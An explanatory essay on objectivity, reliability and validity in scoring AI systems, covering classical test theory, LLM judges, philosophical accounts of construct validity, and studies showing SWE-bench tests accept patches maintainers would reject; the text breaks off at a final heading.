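# Measurability and validity in the scoring of AI systems

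## What makes a score objective, reliable or valid

Evaluators usually give an AI system a set of tasks, score its answers numerically, and use the score as evidence for a claim about the system, such as that it reasons well or writes code that is fit to use. A published set of tasks with its scoring procedure is called a benchmark. Psychologists and educational testers have studied how to draw such claims from test answers since the late nineteenth century, and people who evaluate large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, now borrow much of their vocabulary. The basic terms are objectivity, reliability and validity, and even a fully objective and perfectly reliable score may not support any claim that people care about.

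### From output to claim

An evaluation starts with a system's output, such as an answer, an essay or a program. A scorer is any procedure that turns an output into a score. The evaluator then uses the score to make a claim about the property of interest, which is what they wanted to know about the system. Psychologists call this property the construct.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as an example. The property of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the outputs are short answers to grade-school word problems, and the scorer checks whether each answer exactly matches the key. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for performance on grade-school mathematics, although some models have probably seen its questions in training. They are more reserved about extending the interpretation from "math problems" to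 "logical reasoning", which is a broader claim based on the same outputs, scorer and score.

Most current scoring uses one of four kinds of scorer. An exact-match scorer gives credit when an answer is identical to the one in the answer key. A test suite runs a submitted program on chosen inputs and checks the results. A human rater reads the output and grades it, often with a rubric. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to grade outputs or to pick the better of two. It is the most common type of learned scorer, a scorer that is itself a trained model and so has its own error rates.

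*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for users of LLM judges, borrows a longer version of the chain from the social sciences. This version starts with all the possible definitions of a concept, narrows them to one stated definition, and only then moves to the indicator (here the LLM judge) and the scores. Under this scheme, a measurement is valid when people can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the stated definition, so an evaluator who never settled on one has nothing to compare the scores with.

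### A scorer that counts words

Scoring is objective when it follows a fixed procedure whose result does not depend on who applies it. Exact matching and test suites are objective in this sense, but a teacher's mark for an essay is not. Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim someone bases on it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that support must consist of, but on any account the same score can be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

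Suppose a company sells a scorer that counts the words in an answer and presents the count as a measure of answer quality. Someone asks two systems why ice floats. The first answers, "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid." The second answers, "Ice floats because cold things are always lighter than warm things, and because the air above the water pulls the ice up towards the surface." The scorer gives the first answer 13 and the second 25. Anyone who repeats the count will get the same numbers, so the scoring is objective and, on these texts, perfectly reliable. But it is not a valid measure of quality, because it gives the wrong answer a higher score than the correct one.

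The score is correct as a claim about length. Traub and Rowley (1991) make the same point about ordinary examinations in *Understanding Reliability*, a teaching module for educational testers. A score of 49 on an objectively scored test contains no error as a count of correct answers. It is much less certain as a measure of some ability, because another person of equal ability, or the same person on another day, might have scored differently.

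Real scorers have resembled the word counter. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, describe how Ellis Page built a program in 1966 that graded 276 high-school essays from 32 measurable features. Its grades had a multiple correlation of 0.65 with the average human grade, after adjustment. Page distinguished an essay's true characteristics ("trins") from measurable approximations of them ("proxes"). For example, apt choice of words is a trin, and the share of uncommon words can serve as its prox. Page acknowledged that he was settling for proxes, arguing that nobody understood human judgement of essays well enough to program it.

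Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, examines a much-publicised 2012 study which reported that commercial essay-scoring programs were about as accurate as human readers. The study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, and Perelman argues that without a definition nobody can judge the validity of the scores. In half of the eight sets of student texts, the human readers had marked understanding of a passage, not writing. One question asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the obstacles. Perelman is fairly confident that a simple program could score such answers very well by counting key words, phrases and their synonyms, but adds that it "would not in any way be assessing writing". Its agreement with the human marks would therefore not show that it could score writing.

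### Reliability and the limit it sets

Classical test theory, the standard account of reliability, begins with a thought experiment. Traub and Rowley imagine a student who takes the same mathematics test again and again without learning, tiring or remembering anything. The scores scatter around an average. That average is the student's true score, T, and the difference between it and any single observed score, X, is the error, E:

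$$X = T + E$$

In their illustration, 100 imagined testings give an average of 19.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

A "true score" (T) is only the expected score over repeated testing. Traub and Rowley give the example of a student whose test-taking skill produces scores above the student's real achievement every time. This student has a high true score, which includes the upward bias because only the scatter around T counts as error. For the word counter, T is the expected number of words.

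A reliability figure also depends on what the evaluator repeats. If the evaluator runs the word counter twice on the same text, E is zero. If the evaluator asks the system the question again and counts the words in the new answer, the length will probably change, making E nonzero. Similarly, an LLM judge may consistently give one verdict under one wording of its instructions and a different verdict under another.

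For a group of test-takers, the theory turns the equation into a statement about variances. Errors average out to zero and do not correlate with true scores, so the two variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_X = \sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E \qquad\qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_X}$$

An observed variance of 100 could be made up of 90 true-score variance and 10 error variance, for a reliability of 0.90, or 40 true-score variance and 60 error variance, for a reliability of 0.40. Testers can't determine which from one set of total scores. They therefore give the same people two forms of a test that are as nearly equivalent as possible, and use the correlation between the forms to estimate the reliability. Traub and Rowley report estimates of 0.63 for a pair of mathematics tests and 0.86 for a pair of vocabulary tests, all taken by the same 199 eighth-grade students. One of these students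 scored 5 on the first mathematics form and 16 on the second.

Reliability limits how well a score can track the property of interest. Call the property Q, and assume that the errors do not correlate with it. The covariance of X with Q is then the covariance of T with Q, because E contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$\text{corr}(X, Q) = \text{corr}(T, Q) \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

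No correlation exceeds 1, so the score's correlation with the property cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. In *Measurement*, part of an online statistics textbook, Lane gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.81, which can correlate with another measure at 0.90 at most. Lane adds that a correlation above this limit is a warning sign. Several brain-imaging studies had reported such correlations with personality measures, and closer examination found serious flaws in their data analysis.

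Reliability sets only a ceiling on the correlation between a score and the property. The other factor in the equation, the correlation between true score and property, can take any value. If it is zero, even a test with a reliability of 0.81 has zero correlation with the property. The word counter's ceiling is 1, and how close it comes depends entirely on whether the longer answers in the set are also the better ones.

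Many of the changes usually recommended for improving a test raise only the ceiling that reliability sets on validity. In Traub and Rowley's module, a teacher has a 30-item test with a reliability of 0.72. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the effect of adding similar items, gives a reliability of about 0.84 for 60 items and 0.91 for 120. Going from 30 to 120 items raises the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.95, but if the true score correlates with the property at only 0.3, the observed correlation rises only from 0.25 to 0.29. Some changes even move reliability and validity in opposite directions. A strict time limit can make scores look more consistent, because people differ consistently in how fast they work, but the test then measures speed more and knowledge less.

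*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks are only a means of estimating capabilities, and that many flawed benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should together give a better estimate than one. This holds for flaws that differ between benchmarks. Averaging does not remove a flaw they all share, such as rewarding a certain answer format.

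### When a reliability figure describes the answers

Reliability is a property of a set of scores, and it depends on who is in the group tested. When the group is similar in ability, true scores vary little, so reliability is lower even though the test is the same. Traub and Rowley describe a teacher who improves every year until nearly all the students score close to the maximum, which lowers the reliability coefficient.

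Reliability coefficients can fail to reflect how accurate an LLM judge is, yet evaluators have begun to quote them as measures of the judge's quality. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements that an answer might contain. Zhu assembled the answers from these elements, so the correct labels were known. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a yes or no for each element and returned usable verdicts on 180 answers. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free labels, even though 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. In simulations at that same error rate, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers differed from one another.

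Zhu counts the judge's false acceptances and false rejections separately. The judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. These rates show that the judge is lenient, which a team could not have learned from a reliability coefficient.

These counts need a reference label for each output, usually a human verdict, against which the evaluator checks the scorer. A false accept occurs when the scorer passes a bad output, and a false reject when it fails a good one. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the scorer passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Bean and colleagues, for example, used an LLM, GPT-4o mini, to pick out relevant articles for their literature review and compared its choices with human labels on 50 articles.

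| Human label | LLM kept the article | LLM dropped the article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 8 | 1 (false reject) | 9 |
| Not relevant | 2 (false accepts) | 39 | 41 |

Sensitivity is 8 out of 9, or 89%, and specificity is 39 out of 41, or 95%. The LLM agreed with the human labels on 47 of the 50 articles, or 94%. This agreement rate makes the LLM look better than it is, because a filter that dropped every article would have agreed on 41, or 82%, with a sensitivity of zero.

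### How 445 benchmark papers score their models

The literature review that used this filter is the broadest survey of validity in LLM benchmarks so far. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The LLM filter cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445. The filter may have excluded some relevant articles. One wrong exclusion among 40 would imply about 40 among the 1,667 it dropped, though an estimate based on a single article could be far off.

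One reviewer coded each paper with a long questionnaire about the property of interest, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer mapped the answers onto a shorter list of options, and the first reviewer checked the result. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on 68.1% of the answers on average. The average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected from uniform random choice and 1 is complete agreement. The review describes this level of agreement as moderate.

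Exact matching was the most common scoring method. Of the 445 papers, 81.3% used it for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used nothing else, so most of these benchmarks scored at least some outputs objectively. LLM judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. The figure for judges is probably out of date, as the sample stops in 2024 and *LLJ Cards* already describes LLM judges as a preferred method across a wide range of tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest rank models without indicating how much of the ranking is due to chance.

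On validity, 53.4% of the papers presented some evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it measured. Even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Two reviewers reading the same paper gave the same answer 53.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.305), so the true share could be quite far from half. Agreement was weaker on whether a paper had explicitly defined the property it set out to measure. The reported share is 78.2%, but the kappa was 0.073, which is barely better than chance.

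## Four philosophical accounts of valid measurement

About half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what its creators claim. The strength of that evidence depends on what it means to measure something, and there are four main accounts. The physicist Percy Bridgman identified a concept with the procedure for measuring it. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined a concept by its place in a network of laws. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, focused on the arguments people base on test scores rather than on the test itself. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues returned the focus to the test and asked what causes its scores.

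One example can illustrate all four accounts. Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to score several AI systems' worked answers to legal and mathematical problems, giving each answer 1 to 10 for "reasoning quality". System A averages 7.8 and system B averages 6.9. The company wants to claim that A reasons better than B.

### The procedure as the concept

In his laboratory, Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009). All existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ones, and it was no longer obvious what "pressure" meant where no earlier instrument worked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For example, people measure the length of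 a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts that should have two names. He allowed a shared name if the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he considered this only a practical justification.

On this view, "reasoning quality" means whatever number this judge returns under this prompt. A has more of it than B, and the company has nothing left to validate. Critics saw this as a serious defect, because if the procedure defines the concept, every procedure is automatically valid, including the word counter if its seller defines quality as word count. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would also multiply without end. Each new prompt would create another kind of reasoning quality, and nobody could state a general law about any of them.

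Bridgman himself later backed away from equating meanings with operations. In 1938 he wrote that this was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and at a 1953 symposium he said he felt he had "created a Frankenstein". By then some psychologists had taken up the idea. Edward Tolman, for instance, defined hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) replied in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a tissue need won't accept this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

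Few people now defend the strict doctrine, although a benchmark paper that reports a score for a capability it never defines comes close to it in practice. Bridgman's caution is still a useful reason for the company to state which judge, version, prompt and rubric it used. The company should also check a replacement judge against the old one on the same answers before treating their scores as interchangeable. Even agreement between the two would need explaining, because measurements of different things can give the same number. *Operationism again*, a contribution to a later dispute about what Bridgman meant, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37.

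### How physicists measured temperature without knowing it

If reasoning quality is something more than the judge's score, the company has to check whether the score tracks it. That seems to require already knowing the reasoning quality of some answers. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) follows it through the history of the thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, breaks the problem into steps. Scientists want to know a quantity X that they can't observe, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y. The inference depends on a law:

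$$X = f(Y)$$

To test the law, they would need the values of both Y and X, but X is what they don't know.

For a thermometer, Y is the level of the liquid. A maker who marks the levels at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the distance between them evenly is assuming that the liquid expands evenly with temperature. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the two marked points but disagreed in between. When mercury read 50°C, alcohol read 44°C and water 26°C.

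Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on the mercury thermometer, 33.7 on the alcohol one and 19.2 on the water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Deciding who was right would have required a thermometer that everyone already trusted.

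In results published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed hardly any theory. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3°C up to about 340°C. Thermometers filled with different gases did not always agree so closely. At 320°C, one containing another gas read almost 3°C lower than the air thermometer. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but had not proved it correct.

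The test does assume that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it. A test with so few assumptions may also be inconclusive, since two types of thermometer could each be consistent and still contradict each other, or every type could fail. The NYU notes on a later chapter point out that Regnault did not show that air expands linearly with temperature. Theoretical support came later. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century physics paper, recounts how William Thomson derived an absolute definition of temperature from thermodynamics, and how he and James Joule found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with it in practice.

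*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites Chang's history as a precedent in discussing how measurement scales develop. The company could use Regnault's test by rewording the judge's prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, scoring the same answers again, and rejecting the judge if the scores scatter.

But the company would learn less from passing the test than Regnault did. He varied the things he suspected of distorting the readings, such as the type of glass and the density of the air. Several LLM judges may all have learned to prefer a confident tone from similar training data, and comparing them with one another won't reveal that shared preference. The word counter passes the test perfectly. The principle of single value is also much less plausible for reasoning quality than for temperature. One answer can be rigorous but hard to follow, another clear but with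 a small gap in the argument, and two careful readers may reasonably rank them differently. If so, disagreement between judges doesn't always mean that one of them is faulty.

Physicists could also anchor their temperature scales to the freezing and boiling points of water, which are nearly the same for everyone, but there is no agreed example of an answer with a reasoning quality of exactly 5. Developers can train an AI system to get higher scores from a judge, whereas water doesn't adapt to the thermometer. Thermodynamics eventually explained why the good thermometers worked, but *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that AI evaluations often use ad hoc metrics with no coherent theory behind them.

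### Defining a property by its relations

Cronbach and Meehl also use the thermometer as an example. People first had a vague notion of temperature from touch. Mercury levels roughly agreed with touch, but observers agreed with each other more about the mercury than about how hot things felt. The mercury also made other regularities easier to see, such as the nearly constant melting point of a substance. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then touch, the original standard, hardly mattered. Cronbach and Meehl say we have "lifted ourselves by our bootstraps", and they consider this legitimate. They think the same happened with intelligence tests. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements, but by 1955 they would not reject a child's score of 135 just because three teachers called the child stupid.

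For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. They call the whole system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws must connect constructs with things people can observe, and others connect constructs with one another. Two different procedures can measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. This is why physicists use the word "temperature" for both the sun and a gas in a room, though no single instrument measures both. Bridgman would have given the two quantities separate names because they are measured by different procedures.

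Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test, X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but other explanations become relevant once someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. For example, X might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit a theory of anxiety better than one of ambition.

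To validate its judge in this way, the company would first have to write down what it expects of reasoning quality. It might expect systems with high scores to do well on unfamiliar logic puzzles, and scores to fall when someone removes a necessary premise from an answer. It might also expect scores not to correlate with politeness. Then it would test these predictions. If scores didn't correlate with politeness, psychologists would call that discriminant evidence.

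Human ratings would be part of the evidence, but they would not automatically settle whether a score is valid. Cronbach and Meehl consider a test that treats counting the dots on a printed figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity". Researchers check the test against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist turns out to have rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots might be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. So if the judge disagrees with human raters, the company can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong.

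The account can also be used to estimate how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task somewhat relevant to creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively take 36% as a lower bound on the relevant share, which would put that share between 36% and 84%. The company could do this with answer length only if it was sure that good reasoning is unrelated to length, which seems doubtful.

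This depends on people accepting roughly the same network. If one team thinks good reasoning must reach the right answer and another cares only whether each step follows, the same evidence may support the judge for the first team and count against it for the second.

### Looking for the cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree with this approach in *The Concept of Validity*. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They therefore think researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh complain that writers on validity have said a lot about how to investigate it and when to use test scores, but little about what it means for a test to be valid.

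One of the two attributes to consider for the judge is the quality of the reasoning on the page. The company could replace one step of a sound answer with an invalid step of the same length and tone, and see whether the score falls. It could also change the layout without changing the argument, and see whether the score stays the same. From these experiments, the company would learn a good deal about what the judge responds to.

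The other attribute is system A's ability to reason, which the company wants to make a claim about. Here the company would have to show that A has this ability and that the ability causes the better answers. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in Borsboom and colleagues' sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that science can describe real things that nobody can observe directly.

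The two conditions are also quite easy to meet if an attribute does exist. A judge that responds mostly to length and very slightly to logic would pass, because variations in logic cause some variation in its scores. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity* therefore requires the causal relationship to be sufficiently strong. It also separates measurement from prediction. The judge's scores might predict which answers customers will like without measuring reasoning.

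### From a score to a claim

Messick's 1989 account moves validity from the test to the interpretation of its scores. He asked how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take, and he counted the social consequences of using the test as part of validity. Cronbach and Meehl had hinted at this view in 1955, when they wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) gives Messick's account a more practical form. The evaluator writes out every inference between the test answers and the final claim or decision, then checks whether each one is plausible, and more ambitious claims need more support.

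In the example, the company first infers from the judge's verdicts that the scores follow the rubric. It then infers from the answers it scored that A would do better on other problems of the same sort. To say that A will also do better on real contracts, it has to assume that contracts call for the same skills as the test problems. Finally, if it decides to buy A, it assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and that mistakes won't do too much harm. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next. Kane would not call the judge simply valid or invalid, because the early steps might be sound even if the later ones were not.

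*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this way of thinking to AI. Its first example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It's fairly reasonable to conclude that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra. Concluding that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert takes much more evidence, because that claim is much further from what was measured.

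To work out how much more, they ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which people can't. Their longest example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is only about accuracy on such questions, evaluators mainly need to show that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings where they want to apply it. Experts wrote the questions, which helps with coverage, but they may have left out some topics.

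A claim about answering scientific questions in general requires evidence that GPQA scores predict success on other scientific questions. Human experts do much better on GPQA than non-experts, which Salaudeen and colleagues count as partial support, but they would also want scores to correlate with results on real graduate exams and with later performance in scientific work. For a claim about general reasoning ability, they also want evidence that GPQA captures the different parts of reasoning, agrees with other reasoning tests, and doesn't simply reward knowledge or memory. They don't find enough of this evidence in the original GPQA paper.

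Sorting claims this way is more useful to the company than a general warning about validity, because the company can still make the claims its evidence supports. But for constructs, the method needs the network account. Salaudeen and colleagues say that evaluators need an explicit nomological network for AI constructs and that nobody has yet supplied one.

### Where the four verdicts differ

Suppose the company finds that its judge responds only to layout. Answers with numbered steps and a clear conclusion get high scores, whatever the quality of the argument. Among the systems tested so far, the ones with the tidiest layout also happen to reason best, so the scores correlate with success on logic puzzles and with human ratings, but not with politeness.

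| Account | What the company has to show | Verdict on the layout judge |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalism | That it has specified the scoring procedure | Valid by definition |
| Network | That the scores relate to other things as the theory of reasoning predicts | Supported so far, but open to refutation |
| Causal | That reasoning quality exists and causes the differences in scores | Invalid, because layout causes them |
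| Argument | That each inference from score to claim is plausible | Perhaps usable for ranking these systems, but not for a general claim about reasoning |

The network and causal accounts are closer in practice than they appear in the table. Cronbach and Meehl recommended not only correlations but also experiments that change the test-taker's situation and studies of how people arrive at their answers. A good network for reasoning would include the prediction that a new layout leaves the score unchanged. To test it, the company would run the same experiment as a causal theorist, and the judge would fail. The accounts differ most when all the predictions come true. A network theorist can then accept the judge provisionally, while a causal theorist still wants to know whether a real ability produced the scores.

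### Which account suits language models?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for the network account largely because it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. Freiesleben thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says the attribute exists.

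A causal theorist could point to mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside models for the components that produce their behaviour. Freiesleben answers that interpretability results mostly concern narrow things, such as a place, a landmark or the addition of numbers, and are too fragmentary to establish a capability like reasoning. The causal theorist could instead accept that no such attribute exists and conclude that nobody should speak of measuring LLM capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because capability words help people describe and predict what models do. Thirdly, the causal theorist could say that the capability is just the behaviour. But doing well on reasoning tasks doesn't cause a model to do well on other tasks, so this option leaves only a set of statistical relations, much as in the network account.

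I find the second of these replies harder to dismiss than Freiesleben does.

The concept of "reasoning" is useful for prediction only if good results on some tasks predict good results on others. A causal theorist can fairly ask why they would if no common ability produces both.

Freiesleben objects that the argument account offers little help in saying what a complex construct is. Argument theorists can largely agree, since Kane held that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. They can treat the network as one part of the larger argument, and Freiesleben accepts that this part of the dispute may be about emphasis. Freiesleben expects the network account to need ideas from Messick and Kane if researchers understand LLM capabilities better and attention moves to the legal and ethical uses of scores.

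Freiesleben illustrates how a network would work with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build benchmarks for several reasoning tasks, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and combine the results into a weighted score. Across many models, that score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The company's judge gives one number for "reasoning quality" without most of these steps.

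The theory describes people, and LLM abilities may be organised differently. Freiesleben would still start with it, because readers understand "reasoning" in its human sense. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The benchmark may be bad, the human theory may not fit LLMs, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That seems sensible while benchmarks are poor, but researchers who always did so could keep the theory whatever the results. Changing the network also has a drawback, because it changes what "reasoning" means.

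Borsboom and colleagues objected more generally that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to identify them. Freiesleben replies that it is much easier to give an LLM another hundred tasks than to test the same people repeatedly. More data would help fill in a network, but someone would still have to supply the theory.

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron examine questionnaires about well-being and find the logic of construct validation defensible in principle. In practice, they argue, researchers avoid theory, concentrating on correlations between questionnaires and neglecting the philosophical question of what well-being is. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack similarly complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify validity using nomological networks, so the validity of many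 popular measures is unknown.

They object to the practice, so they don't refute Freiesleben, who wants researchers to design the network before the benchmark. But LLMs are cheap to test, which could make the problem worse. The company could correlate its judge with fifty benchmarks in an afternoon and find that most of the correlations are positive, without having said what it means by good reasoning.

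## Tests and answer keys as measures of good work

A company that uses an LLM judge may never find out what determines the scores. Fixed checks avoid this problem because anyone can read the answer key or the test suite. But like the word counter, they can be consistently wrong.

If the answer key to a probability question lists 1/2, an exact-match scorer fails the answer 0.5, which is a false reject. If the question is multiple choice, the scorer passes a model that guessed the right letter, which is a false accept if the test is meant to measure the ability to solve the problem. Scoring the answers again would give the same results. Both kinds of error also occur in software tests, and several groups have measured how often.

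### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Users report bugs and request features in short texts called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a proposed change, called a patch or pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark uses this history:

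1. The benchmark takes an issue that programmers have already resolved, along with the code as it stood before the fix.
2. The model reads the issue and the old code and writes a patch. It does not see the tests.
3. The scorer applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the issue correctly. The other passes both before and after the original fix, and is there to catch damage to the rest of the program.
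4. The patch passes if it passes every test in both sets. A single failure means no credit.

The tests come from the original pull request, so they were written to check one particular solution. One task, from the project pylint, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original programmer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue describing the task. A patch that solves the problem with a function of another name therefore crashes the tests.

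False accepts happen because the tests cover only part of what a program does. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix modified. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, by pakodas, cites a 2026 conference study in which researchers ran each project's full test suite and found that 7.2% to 8.4% of the patches SWE-bench had accepted were broken.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used this set as their standard measure of progress in coding.

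### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

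The maintainers worked in GitHub, the website where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a human or a model had written a patch. Some conditions differed from a normal review. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

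Maintainers vary in what they accept, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only about 68%. They rarely thought the rejected patches were far from mergeable, and on average they rated the human patches 90% of the way there. METR treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

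After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The baseline of 47 patches is small, and METR's error bars leave out its uncertainty. The sample is compatible with a true rate between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. Neither problem seems large enough to close the gap.

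The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: some did not fix the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The tests were meant to catch the first two kinds of problem and did not. A working patch with poor style is a false accept only if passing the tests is taken to mean that the patch is fit to merge, not just that it fixes the bug.

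The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing, and METR calls its evidence for this weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the benchmark score.

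METR also cautions that the gap does not come from an equal comparison, because the models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems, and METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

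### OpenAI withdraws two benchmarks

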